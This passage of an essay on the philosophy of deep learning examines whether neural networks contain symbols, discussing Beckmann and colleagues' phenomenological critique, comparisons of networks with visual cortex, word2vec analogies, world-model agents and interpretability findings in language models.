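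Beckmann and colleagues argue that although deep learning grew out of a programme that rejected symbols, its engineers adopted the word "representation" and most now interpret networks as a cognitivist would. They say researchers often justify this interpretation by appealing to the brain, and they cite a 2022 textbook by Buduma and colleagues as an example. Buduma and colleagues wrote that our eyes obtain raw pixel values but "our brain thinks in terms of edges and contours", and used this to explain why a network's hidden layers learn compressed representations.

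Set out in full, the reasoning has three steps:

1. The brain computes with representations.
2. A deep network resembles the brain.
3. So the network's activations are representations of the same kind.

Researchers rarely state the argument this explicitly. The best support for step 1 comes from experiments like the stimulation of area MT in monkeys. These experiments are evidence for representations but not for symbols, so the argument needs a stronger first step to show that networks contain symbols, even if the other two steps are sound.

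The textbook passage also shows how the comparison between brains and networks can be circular. Buduma and colleagues refer to the "hidden layers of biological neurons in our brain", which describes the brain in vocabulary borrowed from artificial networks, so the resemblance is already built into the description.

### Learning features instead of designing them

Before 2012, engineers usually wrote the first stage of an image recogniser by hand. This stage turned pixels into more useful measurements, called features. In their *Nature* review *Deep learning*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) explained why this was hard. Two photographs of a Samoyed, a white dog that looks rather like a wolf, can have very different pixel values if the dog has moved, while photographs of a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same position against similar backgrounds can have very similar ones. Good features have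 to ignore the pose and the background but respond to the small differences between the animals. In representation learning, a machine finds such features itself from raw data.

The networks that won in 2012 and afterwards were mostly convolutional. In a convolutional layer, each unit takes input from a small patch of the image, and many units apply the same weights, learned in training, to different patches. Suppose a row of pixels has the brightness values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, and each unit subtracts the left pixel of a neighbouring pair from the right one. The units' outputs are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, and the 1 marks the change from dark to light. A pooling unit then takes the largest of these outputs, so it still gives 1 if the edge moves one pixel to the side.

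LeCun and colleagues describe the result as a hierarchy in which the first layer of features represents edges, the second detects motifs made of several edges, the third assembles motifs into parts of objects, and later layers detect whole objects. They describe the higher layers more cautiously, using "typically" for the first two layers, "may" for the third, and "would" for the later ones.

Some networks learn a sequence of edges, parts and objects, but depth doesn't guarantee it. In experiments from 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures with the shape of one thing and the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People said "cat", but the networks often classified the pictures by the skin. A network that recognises an elephant from a patch of grey wrinkles doesn't need to assemble a trunk, ears and legs. Wichmann (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs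 justice*, notes that some later networks rely on shape to a degree similar to humans.

### Word vectors and their analogies

An embedding is a list of numbers that a network uses for an input, usually much shorter than the input's original code. Hinton's family-tree network had learned six numbers for each of its 24 people. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google released word2vec, a method that learned similar lists for vocabularies of up to a million words.

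In one version of word2vec, each word starts with a vector, a list of a few hundred random numbers. The program goes through a large collection of text and uses each word's vector to predict nearby words. When a prediction is poor, the program adjusts the vectors slightly. "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" appear near similar words, so their vectors become similar, even though the program is never given a definition of a weekday.

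Mikolov and colleagues also found that differences between vectors seemed to have meanings. Subtract the vector for "man" from the vector for "king", add the one for "woman", and the result lies near "queen". With invented vectors of only two numbers, it might look like this:

| Word | Vector | Distance from king − man + woman |
|---|---|---|
| man | (3, −1) | 6.1 |
| woman | (3, 1) | 6.1 |
| king | (9, −2) | 2.0 |
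| queen | (8, 4) | 4.1 |
| road | (1, 7) | 10.6 |

The calculation is (9, −2) − (3, −1) + (3, 1) = (9, 0). "Queen" is much closer to this point than "road", but "king" is closer still. This happens with real word vectors too, because "man" and "woman" occur in such similar contexts that the difference between them is small, and adding it to "king" gives a point close to "king". The standard test excludes the three words in the question from the possible answers, which hides this problem. Tal Linzen showed in 2016 that on some kinds of question, such as those about plurals, one can do well by ignoring the difference and picking the nearest neighbour of the third word.

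The analogies attracted attention because they suggested that word vectors had reusable parts. If the same difference meant "female" in "queen", "aunt" and "actress", it would be a separable component that keeps its content in new combinations, and it might meet two of the four criteria for a symbol. The analogy test is too lenient to establish this. Better scores would also not show that word2vec uses a direction for "female", because the program never subtracts "man" from "king" when it predicts neighbouring words. Researchers do the subtraction afterwards, so the direction might be useful only to them.

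Word2vec also gives the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that lends money the same vector. Later language models begin with one vector per word or word fragment and then change it according to the surrounding text. That makes them far better at language, but it also means we can't look up a word's contribution to a sentence in a table of vectors.

### What LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wrote about symbols

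Beckmann and colleagues cite the 2015 review by LeCun and colleagues as a leading example of the cognitivist reading, quoting its opening description of machines that "automatically discover the representations needed for detection or classification". The quotation is accurate but supports only the claim that networks learn representations. Later in the review, LeCun and colleagues contrast symbols with what networks do.

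In what LeCun and colleagues call the logic-inspired paradigm, a symbol's only property is that it is identical or not identical to other symbols. It has no internal structure that matters to its use, and to reason with it a system must bind it to the variables in well-chosen rules. Neural networks, by contrast, "just use" large vectors of activity, large tables of weights and simple functions to make fast, intuitive inferences, they write. A translation network of that time could read an English sentence, compress it into a single vector and produce a French sentence from that vector. LeCun and colleagues thought this success raised serious doubts about whether understanding a sentence requires internal symbolic expressions and rules of inference. They end by calling for new methods that replace the rule-based manipulation of symbols with operations on large vectors.

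Bengio, LeCun and Hinton repeated this in their Turing Award lecture, *Deep Learning for AI* (2021). They say that the symbols people use to communicate are external, and that a network converts them into internal vectors. Most of what a network has learned about Tuesday will also apply to Thursday, because their vectors are similar. Hinton had already claimed this advantage for distributed representations in 1986.

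The psychologist Gary Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs symbols, reads Hinton the same way. In *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, published in Noema, he counts Hinton among those who have generally presented networks as an alternative to symbol manipulation. Marcus wants the opposite of what Beckmann and colleagues want from deep learning, so his reading is a useful check on theirs.

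Beckmann and colleagues' interpretation still has some merit. LeCun and colleagues say that each active component of a word vector can be interpreted as a separate feature of the word, and that distributed representations let a network generalise to new combinations of features. With 20 features that are each present or absent, there are over a million possible combinations, and the network need not have seen most of them. A feature that is separate and recombines in this way has some of the properties of a symbol, even if LeCun and colleagues dislike the word. Their account leaves out the fourth criterion, however, since they describe no rules that depend on a feature's form.

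The other two claims of neuro-representationalism are harder to find in the review. Its examples of things that networks represent are houses, cars, people and pets, none of which belongs to physics. The review doesn't discuss conscious experience. On realism, Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, classified five papers on machine learning by their implicit philosophy and found none that treated the structures in networks as existing independently in nature. Three treated them as constructs that people impose for practical purposes. This is weak evidence, because one person classified the papers and chose them partly for being easy to follow, but it doesn't support the idea that a strong scientific realism entered deep learning with the word "representation".

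### Predicting neurons

Step 2 is the claim that a deep network resembles the brain. Some of the resemblance is by design. LeCun and colleagues say that the simple and complex cells of the visual cortex directly inspired convolutional and pooling layers. A designed resemblance shows little about what networks learn, so it was more impressive when an unplanned one appeared.

Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, recorded from 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of macaques while the animals looked at 5,760 images. IT is the highest stage of the pathway that monkeys and humans use to recognise objects. Each image showed an object from one of eight categories, such as faces, chairs or boats, at varying sizes, positions and angles on an unrelated background.

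They then ran the same images through thousands of small convolutional networks. For each site, they fitted a weighted sum of a network's output units to the site's responses to some of the images, and tested how well that sum predicted the site's responses to the rest. Networks that categorised the objects better also predicted the neural responses better. Among networks the researchers had tuned for categorisation, the correlation between the two was 0.78, although they had used no neural data in the tuning.

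Yamins and colleagues then built a larger network with four layers and 1,250 output units. They selected it for its performance on objects from categories that did not overlap with the eight. It categorised the test images as well as a program that read the categories off the IT recordings. It also predicted 48.5 per cent of the explainable variance at a typical site, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. Explainable variance is the part of a neuron's variation from image to image that isn't noise. A model that always predicted the neuron's average response would score 0 per cent, and a perfect model would score 100 per cent.

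One of their controls, which bears on the symbol claim, was a hypothetical observer that knew every object's category and nothing else. If IT neurons were simply symbols for "face", "chair" and so on, this observer should have predicted their responses very well. It did better than chance but clearly worse than the network. The neurons carried much information besides the category, and that information is more like the graded activity in a network than like a list of names.

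Later studies also compared network layers with visual areas that come before IT. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* reports the usual finding that earlier layers of a trained network better predict V4, the area that provides most of IT's input, while later layers better predict IT. In *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*, the layer that best predicted V4 was usually higher than the one that best predicted V1, the primary visual cortex. This order did not appear in an untrained network with the same architecture, so the architecture alone can't explain it.

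### The objection from Bowers and colleagues

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) argued that predicting the activity of neurons doesn't show that a network works like a visual system. Their example was a digital clock, which can perfectly predict the position of a mechanical clock's hands but works without gears.

They supported it with an experiment by Marin Dujmović and colleagues, who added small patches of pixels to photographs in positions that indicated the object's category. The network learned to use the patch instead of the object. The researchers then compared the network with recordings from macaque IT, using a method that tests whether the same pairs of images produce similar responses in both. For certain positions of the patches, the network scored as high as one that had learned from ordinary photographs. Dujmović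 and colleagues had to choose the positions carefully to get this result, so it shows that such a score is possible but not that it is typical. But shape and texture are correlated in ordinary photographs, and Bowers and colleagues suggest that a network could use an elephant's texture to predict the activity of neurons that respond to its shape.

They also pointed out how little data there was. Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by their similarity to the brain, based its scores for IT on five studies of just three monkeys. The same networks ranked very differently on two V1 datasets, with one scoring 0.783 on the first and 0.245 on the second. Even networks with random weights, which can't recognise anything, often predicted brain activity fairly well.

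The last point is less damaging than it sounds, because training does improve the predictions. Storrs and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well*, found that trained networks accounted for 57 per cent more of the explainable variance than untrained ones. But they also found that networks with quite different designs did about equally well, which supports Bowers and colleagues, since we can't use a good score to identify which design the brain shares.

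Other replies disagreed about where the field was heading. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defended deep networks as a general framework for modelling in psychology, and Wichmann observed that models often later succeed where they now fail. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, accepted the criticism and said the mismatch with human vision was getting worse as networks became larger and more accurate.

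Later work suggests that the answer depends on what one measures. In 2025 Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf compared more than 600 networks and found that the match to primate behaviour kept improving with network size, while the match to neurons levelled off. Object recognition is also no longer the only training task that produces a good match to neurons. *Hierarchical temporal prediction captures motion processing along the visual pathway* describes a model that learns, without labels, to predict the next moments of a film. The model predicted V1 responses to films of natural scenes at least as well as networks trained to recognise images. A successor with feedback connections, described in *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction as a model of the mammalian dorsal visual pathway*, matched mouse visual cortex more closely than the models it was compared with.

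So step 2 is partly true. Trained networks and the visual cortex carry a lot of the same information about images, and it appears in roughly the same order across their stages. Step 3 also requires them to share a mechanism, and whether they do is still an open question.

### From activations to representations

Suppose step 2 were completely true and a network predicted every neuron in IT. Researchers would have predicted each neuron with a weighted sum of many units, so no single unit would have to correspond to any single neuron. A perfect score therefore would not show that the two systems divide the world into the same items. It would let researchers attribute to the network whatever the neurons' activity as a whole represents, but not a symbol for "face" unless someone had already found one in the monkey.

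Step 3 can also fail because "representation" changes meaning partway through the argument. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, distinguishes two senses. In the functional sense, common in neuroscience and AI, a representation is a pattern of activity with identifiable effects on behaviour. In the relational sense, which philosophers of science use for models, it corresponds to something in the world. A network's hidden activations are trivially representations in the functional sense, since they affect its output. Because the same word covers both senses, it is easy to forget that showing they are also representations in the relational sense takes an argument.

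Duede accepts that a trained network as a whole represents something, because its inputs and outputs stand for states of a real system. For example, a network might take a basketball player's height and weight and predict the points the player scores per game. That doesn't mean that each hidden unit stands for some aspect of the player. Duede compares networks to a simulation physicists once used for flowing liquids, in which particles hop around a flat grid in discrete steps. The simulation gets the large-scale flow right, but the grid doesn't show what a real liquid is like. In Duede's view, the evidence did not justify a general belief that the parts of a network match parts of the real system any better than the grid does. Researchers who study the insides of networks have since gathered much more evidence on particular parts.

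Engineers have a practical argument for representations. They can take an image's embedding, the activations it produces in the second-to-last layer of a trained network, feed it to a new program, and get good results on a task the network wasn't trained for. Beckmann and colleagues reply that the embedding corresponds to one image rather than to a general property, that the engineer is the one who chooses to use it, and that nobody can recover the exact image from it.

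The first two replies are good objections to the symbol claim, though the first doesn't apply to word2vec, which gives a word the same vector wherever it occurs. The third sets too high a standard, since the word "Paris" stands for Paris even though nobody can reconstruct the city from it. Losing detail is part of what makes a representation useful, as with the Samoyed's pose. The second reply has a limit, because the network's own last layer uses the same activations to produce its answer. They would exist and affect the output even if no engineer had ever copied them.

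### An agent that drives inside its own model

Deep learning came closest to the experience claim in work on agents, programs that choose actions and learn from rewards. Beckmann and colleagues note that teachers typically introduce this subject with a picture of a brain facing a world. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber gave the agent a separate component that modeled its world. One of their tasks was a simple video game, seen from above, in which a car must follow a winding track.

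| Component | What it receives | What it produces | Adjustable numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | the current image, 64 × 64 pixels in colour | a code of 32 numbers | about 4.3 million |
| Memory | the code and the car's latest action | a prediction of the next code, and an internal state of 256 numbers | about 422,000 |
| Controller | the code and the memory's internal state | steering, acceleration and braking | 867 |

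Ha and Schmidhuber trained the components in order:

1. They recorded 10,000 drives in which the car acted at random.
2. They trained the vision component to compress each image into 32 numbers from which it could roughly redraw the image.
3. They trained the memory component to predict the next code. Since the future is uncertain, it gives a range of possible codes with their probabilities.
4. They tried out many versions of the controller on the track and repeatedly varied the ones that scored best.

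The tiny controller computes each of the three actions as a weighted sum of its 288 inputs, so nearly everything the agent has learned about the game is in the other two components. With all three components, the agent averaged 906 points over 100 tracks, above the 900 that counted as solving the game. A controller that received only the code for the current image averaged 632.

In a second game, the agent had to dodge fireballs. This time the controller trained entirely in an imaginary version of the game, which the memory component generated code by code. When Ha and Schmidhuber put the controller into the real game, it survived for an average of about 1,100 time steps, well above the 750 required.

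This looks like the experience claim written as a program, because the controller never receives pixels, only codes and predictions made by other parts of the agent. It can even learn in a world that exists only in the memory component. Beckmann and colleagues say that this kind of learning becomes "a direct mathematical formalization" of neuro-representationalism once one adds that the internal model is what the agent perceives.

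The argument depends on that addition, but nothing in the program supplies it. There is no reason to think that 867 weights perceive anything. Even if the agent were conscious, the same question would arise as with the driver. The 32 numbers are the vehicle, and their content may be a bend in the track. Frith could say that the agent experiences its code, and Clark could say that it uses the code to get access to the track, but they would be describing the same program. Ha and Schmidhuber cited evidence that the brain's predictions govern what we perceive, which is a weaker claim than that we perceive the predictions.

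The designers also chose to separate the model from the world. Other agents learn to go straight from images to actions without a separate model, and many of them play video games very well. So *World Models* shows that an agent can act on a model, but not that it has to.

Ha and Schmidhuber could check their agent's predictions from outside because its world was a game whose state they could inspect. This matters to the realism claim because Hohwy thinks nobody can check their own brain's predictions this way. When Ha and Schmidhuber made the imaginary fireball game too predictable, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing. It survived for more than 2,000 steps in the imaginary game and fewer than 200 in the real one. This gap showed that the model was wrong about the monsters, and they didn't need a theory of how minds relate to reality to see it.

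Agents of this kind have since become much more capable. In 2025 Danijar Hafner and colleagues published Dreamer, which practises inside a world model it has learned. It handled more than 150 tasks with the same settings and learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without examples from human players. That year Google DeepMind also presented Genie 3, a network that generates a world from a written description and lets a user walk around in it for a few minutes. Here "world model" means something a person can look at on a screen rather than an inner picture that only the agent can see. Other researchers use the term for structure that a network may have learned without a component built for it, and they have devised tests for that structure.

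## The phenomenological rejection of symbols in deep learning (2023)

Engineers who called a network's activations "representations" rarely considered what the word implied. In *An Alternative to Cognitivism*, Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023) argued that using it usually committed them to neuro-representationalism. They thought phenomenologists' descriptions of experience offered a better way to understand what a trained network does.

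The paper is a milder journal version of the preprint *Rejecting Cognitivism*. Beckmann and colleagues "reject" the cognitivist interpretation of deep learning in the preprint's abstract, but "propose an alternative" to it in the journal. They also added a paragraph saying that theirs is not the only valid approach. Most of their arguments against symbols appear in both versions and still aim to show that the cognitivist interpretation is wrong, which they don't need to show in order to propose a useful alternative.

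### Comparing a representation with the world

A programmer who decides that a 1 in cell 7 means "the light is red" can check the tape against the traffic light. Beckmann and colleagues argue that nobody can check their own mental representations against the world in this way because, by the cognitivist's own account, a person has access only to the representations. Cognitivists therefore can't prove that an external world exists, and they can't explain what connects a symbol to what it stands for. Replacing the programmer with a network that learns doesn't obviously help, since someone would still have to explain how the learned states relate to the world.

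This argument is conceptual, so no recording from a brain or a network could refute it. Like Zahavi's dilemma about the brain, it works best against the experience claim, the source of the idea that we have access only to our representations. Someone who accepts only the symbol claim can still say that the driver can check a first impression by looking at the traffic light again.

The argument is even weaker when applied to artificial networks, because researchers can compare a network with things outside it, as Ha and Schmidhuber did with their agent's model of its game. They are in much the same position as the programmer, except that they have to discover the code instead of choosing it. A phenomenologist could answer that the researchers are still comparing the network with something they experience. But that is true of every measurement in science, so it's no special reason to doubt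 that networks contain symbols.

Beckmann and colleagues also consider the objection that artificial networks must rely on symbols because they run on digital computers, which are in effect Turing machines. They reply that the numbers on the tape don't explicitly stand for anything, because the programmer never chose what they would stand for. I think their conclusion is right, but the same reasoning would also support false conclusions.

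If a state is a symbol only when somebody has chosen its meaning, then no learned state could be a symbol, and looking inside a network to find out would be pointless. A better reply would be that the computer's symbols stand for numbers, such as an activation of 0.75, and that whether this activation stands for redness is a separate question.

### Representations for the engineer

Beckmann and colleagues object to embeddings because it is the engineer who chooses to use them, and they extend this objection to anything researchers find inside a network. A pattern of activations that correlates with edges in an image may represent edges only for the researchers who interpret it that way.

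This argument is partly conceptual and partly empirical. No experiment could remove the difference between a state an observer can learn from and a state the system itself uses, as with the thermometer and the driver's firing pattern. But experimenters can find out which kind a given pattern is by changing it and watching the output, as they did with area MT in monkeys. Beckmann and colleagues might want more, since they ask whether a network has representations "for itself". If that means the network must take its own states to stand for things, the monkey experiments wouldn't meet the standard either.

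Deep networks may not represent anything for the engineers who use them. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) examines what philosophers of science require before a model represents its target. On the more demanding accounts, scientists have to interpret the model, which people who use deep networks generally don't do. By that standard, an engineer who reuses an embedding just because it works has not yet made it a representation of anything. The less demanding accounts focus on whether people can use the model to draw conclusions about the target, but applying them to ordinary networks risks making the idea of representation trivial. The paper proposes that networks can represent their targets when theory constrains how their designers build them.

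### Whether activations break down into operations on symbols

Beckmann and colleagues' most empirical argument is that networks are "non-decomposable", meaning that nobody can break a network's activity down into operations on symbols. They prefer this word to "uninterpretable" because they accept that researchers can interpret some parts of some networks. They qualify the claim with "so far at least", so they evidently think later research could change it.

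To make the claim precise, they borrow a standard from Timo Freiesleben and colleagues (2022), who call a model "elementwise representational" if all its variables, relations and parameters stand for something in the phenomenon. Even quite simple networks don't seem to meet this standard, but ordinary software doesn't either. A program that follows written rules about traffic lights has loop counters and memory addresses that stand for nothing on the road. So a network could fail to meet the standard and still contain symbols.

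Researchers had found units that respond strongly to particular concepts. Beckmann and colleagues replied that these findings show only that some such units exist, and that the same units may also do other things. This is a good reply to the view that the units are symbols, since a symbol has to stand for one thing. It is less effective against the claim that the units represent something, and Beckmann and colleagues allow that a region of a network can have a particular role in turning inputs into outputs.

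Rabiza describes a way of explaining networks that only requires researchers to identify the neurons, layers, circuits or activation patterns that matter to a decision and work out what each contributes. A network could be decomposable in this sense without containing any symbols, just as a mechanic can explain what each part of an engine does.

Beckmann and colleagues also find it unclear how a network could carry out symbolic operations at a higher level if nothing inside it works like a symbol. Smolensky's tensor products show how it could, since no single unit in them has to stand for John or Mary. But he designed them by hand, so they don't show that training produces such a network.

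### Is cognitivism a philosophical choice?

Beckmann and colleagues write that the cognitivist reading of networks "isn't motivated by technical reasons" but comes from a philosophical worldview. They may be right about its origin, but that doesn't show that the reading is false. Kepler found one of his laws of planetary motion, which is still taught today, while looking for musical harmonies in the motions of the planets.

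They also say that there are few technical or empirical reasons to attribute symbols to networks. This claim rests on the evidence available in early 2023, and later findings can make it outdated. How much to require of a symbol remains a philosophical choice. Researchers who agree about everything a network does can still disagree about whether one of its states has to stand for exactly one thing to count as a symbol.

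Williams and colleagues agree that research on the internal workings of networks contains unexamined assumptions and concepts. They conclude that philosophers should work with the researchers to clarify them, which is a more natural response than giving up the search for representations. Phenomenology has philosophical assumptions too, so cognitivism's assumptions are no reason to prefer phenomenology.

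### Computational phenomenology

Beckmann and colleagues call their alternative "computational phenomenology". Like Husserl, they suspend judgement about whether an external world exists, what it contains and how the mind relates to it. They distinguish three sources of knowledge about cognition: measurements of the brain, descriptions of experience, and computational models. They count models as a source because a trained network generates its own data rather than merely summarising data from elsewhere.

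Neuroscientists who compare artificial neural networks with the visual cortex ignore experience. Computational phenomenologists instead compare networks with experience, without reference to the brain. They start from the world as someone experiences it, isolate one process, such as telling which way up a room is, and compare it with how a trained network does a similar task.

Unlike earlier methods, this one leaves out the brain. In 1996 Francisco Varela proposed neurophenomenology, in which descriptions of experience and measurements of the brain constrain each other. Beckmann and colleagues otherwise follow Dreyfus's account of skill, but they criticise him for describing skills as people experience them and then attributing what he found to the brain.

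#### The cane and the weights

Merleau-Ponty argued that once a blind man is used to his cane, he perceives with it, and its tip becomes a sensitive part of him. On the view Merleau-Ponty opposed, the man first works out the cane's position from its pressure on his hand, and then the shape of an object from the cane's position, but Merleau-Ponty thought habit relieves him of this task.

Beckmann and colleagues compare forming such a habit to training a neural network. Merleau-Ponty said that past experiences settle into habits, like sediment at the bottom of a liquid, instead of remaining as separate records. Training examples likewise make small changes to a network's weights, which the network then uses to process every new input. Beckmann and colleagues think training gives the network something like the "optimal grip" on the world that Merleau-Ponty thought a body aims for, without requiring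 detailed representations of the world's properties.

The comparison is a reasonable description of training, but it doesn't rule out symbols. The man might still make the inference unconsciously, just as cognitivists said experienced drivers follow rules unconsciously. Beckmann and colleagues conclude that unconscious symbols don't exist, but their method can't justify this conclusion because it suspends questions about what lies behind experience.

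#### Rotated rooms and RotNet

Max Wertheimer, a founder of Gestalt psychology, had a person look at a room through a mirror that tilted it by 45 degrees. After a few minutes, the room suddenly looked upright again. Merleau-Ponty argued that the person had begun to inhabit the room in the mirror, with the arms and legs needed to open its cupboard or sit at its table. He thought that objects, particularly faces, show a person which way up things should be.

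Spyros Gidaris, Praveer Singh and Nikos Komodakis (2018) trained a network called RotNet to predict whether a photograph had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Maps of its activity show high values over faces. Beckmann and colleagues conclude that the network has learned a method similar to the one people use.

The maps are only suggestive, because they show where the network is active, not what its answer depends on. A better test would be to cover the faces and see whether RotNet makes more mistakes. The tasks also differ, since RotNet chooses among four answers while the person regains the ability to act in a room. Beckmann and colleagues acknowledge that networks typically lack a body and, unlike a person, don't visit the parts of a face in order.

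Even if the trick is the same, the similarity doesn't favour an account without representations. To use a face as a clue, RotNet has to respond to faces and their orientation, and a cognitivist would say it represents both. Gidaris and colleagues called their paper *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations*, and Beckmann and colleagues cite it elsewhere as an example of the language they oppose.

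They also point out that a network trained only on upright faces fails on upside-down ones, much as people find an inverted face strange and hard to read. In their view, a network that translated images into symbols could simply have reversed the rotation. But a symbolic program with rules for upright faces would also fail unless its programmer had included a rule for rotating faces.

#### Mental images and DeepDream

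Sartre denied that imagining something means looking at a copy of it stored in the mind. He observed that a person can imagine the Pantheon without being able to count its columns, and can imagine a friend from the front and in profile at once. He concluded that a mental image is an act of consciousness rather than an object inside it. As Beckmann and colleagues put it, someone who imagines a red thing "imagines redly", by reactivating part of the process that recognises red things rather than by retrieving a stored symbol for red.

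They draw a parallel with DeepDream, a technique that Alexander Mordvintsev and colleagues published in 2015. It starts with an image of random noise and gradually changes it to increase the score that a network trained to classify photographs gives to a chosen label. The resulting images often have an indefinite number of parts and mix several viewpoints, like the images Sartre described. DeepDream shows that weights trained for recognition can also help produce images, as one would expect if imagination reuses the habits of perception.

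In DeepDream, the network only scores each version of the image, and a separate procedure uses the scores to change the pixels. So DeepDream is a poor illustration of Beckmann and colleagues' suggestion that a mental image corresponds to one run of a network from input to output.

Beckmann and colleagues add that a Turing machine cannot explain a vague mental image of the Pantheon, because the machine either has a stored copy or has nothing to retrieve. This argument confuses symbols with pictures. A detailed picture of the Pantheon would show a definite number of columns, but the words "a temple with a row of columns" do not specify how many there are. A defender of symbols can therefore also use the vagueness of mental images as an argument against stored pictures.

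#### Concepts and words

Beckmann and colleagues accept that people who think can produce and use symbols such as words, but they deny that thinking consists of operations on internal representations. They describe two roles of a concept, recognition and inference. The concept of a cat lets someone recognise cats and infer that a cat is a mammal and has four legs. Someone who has never seen a platypus can still make such inferences about it. Image classifiers can model recognition, and language models, which learn to predict missing words, can model inference. In both cases, they identify the concept with the process of using it, not with a stored item. They add that these comparisons are limited because people learn language with others, and networks have nothing equivalent to a shared world.

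### What the parallels establish

Beckmann and colleagues draw fairly modest conclusions from these cases. They say that simple mathematical functions, adjusted by a simple learning rule, can come to use tricks similar to ours, and that we can think of learning as something that happens within experience. They explicitly do not claim that networks with a similar structure have experiences.

Parallels like these can be a good source of hypotheses. For example, Beckmann and colleagues suggest that phenomenologists investigate whether people also rely on faces to tell which way up a scene is. They also hope that descriptions of experience might inspire a learning rule more plausible than backpropagation.

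But the parallels cannot show that networks lack symbols, because each parallel could also hold for a network that has symbols. Much of the comparison relies on opacity. Researchers can't say how networks work, just as people can't say how their own habits work, but the reasons differ. A driver has no access to the mechanism behind her habit, whereas a researcher can read every number in the network but hasn't yet made sense of them. Better tools could help the researcher understand the network without making the driver's habit any clearer to her. So the opacity of networks in 2023 was weak support for the idea that some processes are non-decomposable by nature.

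Towards the end of the paper, Beckmann and colleagues concede that an engineer may use either framework. She might use computational phenomenology to study learning as lived experience, as when someone learns to drive or play chess, and neuro-representationalism to study something that happens in the physical world, such as the perception of a certain wavelength.

This makes sense as advice about methods, but it fits badly with their rejection of unconscious symbols. If there are no such symbols, an engineer who uses neuro-representationalism to study wavelengths is using a false theory, however convenient it may be. The two cases also overlap. A learner driver who brakes at a red light is both acquiring a skill and responding to light of a certain wavelength, and both presumably involve the same brain processes.

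### Who holds all three claims?

Beckmann and colleagues say that neuro-representationalism is "pervasive" in deep learning, though often implicit. The table compares the views of the main authors they cite with the three claims.

| Cited authors | Realism claim | Symbol claim | Experience claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churchland and Sejnowski | accept an external reality, with reservations about scientific truth | argue against sentences in the head | not made |
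| Frith | does not need it | not cited for it | accepts |
| Metzinger | accepts | not cited for it | accepts |
| LeCun, Bengio and Hinton | not discussed | contrast symbols with what networks do | not discussed |
| Buduma and colleagues | not stated in the quoted passage | mention representations but not symbols | not stated in the quoted passage |
| Ha and Schmidhuber | not discussed | not made | make a weaker claim about prediction |

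None of them clearly holds all three. Metzinger comes closest, with two, but he is a philosopher of mind, not a deep-learning researcher. Beckmann and colleagues also cite two machine-learning papers for the claim that we experience a model made by the brain. One, by Damian Mrowca and colleagues, is about predicting physical events. The other, by Vincent Sitzmann and colleagues, is about a type of network that represents signals such as images. Beckmann and colleagues quote nothing about conscious experience from either paper.

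Their list of researchers who interpret networks as symbolic computers also changed between versions. The preprint listed five works. The journal's list keeps only one of these, by Yutaka Matsuo and colleagues, and adds two others. One of the additions is the 2015 review by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, although it contrasts networks with symbolic reasoning.

Beckmann and colleagues could answer that people seldom state their implicit assumptions, so quotations won't contain this one. That is reasonable, but they would then need other evidence, such as a survey like Favela and Machery's. Frequent use of the word "representation" doesn't show that deep-learning researchers generally accept neuro-representationalism.

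### Three tiers of understanding

Pierre Beckmann later defended representations in networks. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2026, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that language models can have forms of understanding. They reject the view that a language model only matches statistical patterns in sequences of words. They hold that understanding consists in seeing connections, and distinguish three tiers of it.

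The lowest tier, conceptual understanding, connects different appearances of the same thing. A model has it when it forms a feature, which they describe as an internal representation "functionally analogous" to a human concept. They ask four things of a feature before comparing it with a concept:

- It responds to many different descriptions or images of the thing.
- It responds strongly only to that thing.
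- It has a causal role in the model's behaviour, which researchers can test by changing it.
- The model can apply it incorrectly.

Their main example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of Anthropic's models. For the last condition, they rely partly on an argument that training selects internal states for their effects and so gives those states a function, which the states can fail to perform.

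The second tier, state-of-the-world understanding, connects features into facts. For example, a model might connect a feature for Marie Curie with one for physicists. It can also keep track of a changing situation, as Othello-GPT does. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained this small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it a board or the rules. It still learned to suggest legal moves, even in games whose opening was missing from its training data.

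Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a simple probe could read the state of every square from Othello-GPT's activations if it classified discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". When researchers changed the internal state for a disc, the model suggested moves that were legal only on the altered board. This kind of test can show whether a network uses a pattern that an engineer has found in it. A sceptic could object that decoding alone isn't enough, because an expert could find jet streams in a climate model's output even though the model may have no variable for them.

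The highest tier, principled understanding, connects many facts through one rule. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers that wrap around after 112, as hours do on a clock. For instance, 55 + 71 is 126, which becomes 13 after subtracting 113. At first the network memorised the examples, but after about 10,000 passes through them it began to answer new sums correctly. It had learned to treat each number as a rotation, with each step being 1/113 of a circle, or about 3.19 degrees. Rotating by 55 steps and then by 71 gives about 401.4 degrees, which is a full turn plus 41.4 degrees, or 13 steps. The network does this at several speeds of rotation at once and combines the results to make the correct answer stand out from its neighbours.

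Beckmann and Queloz think language models usually work less neatly than this, through a "motley mix" of mechanisms that range from memorised text and crude shortcuts to general rules and often operate at the same time. When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates the total at roughly 92 while others work out the final digits, and together they give 95. Sometimes a poor mechanism overrides a good one. For example, a model may have a mechanism that checks whether an argument is logically valid and still reject a valid argument because its premises are implausible.

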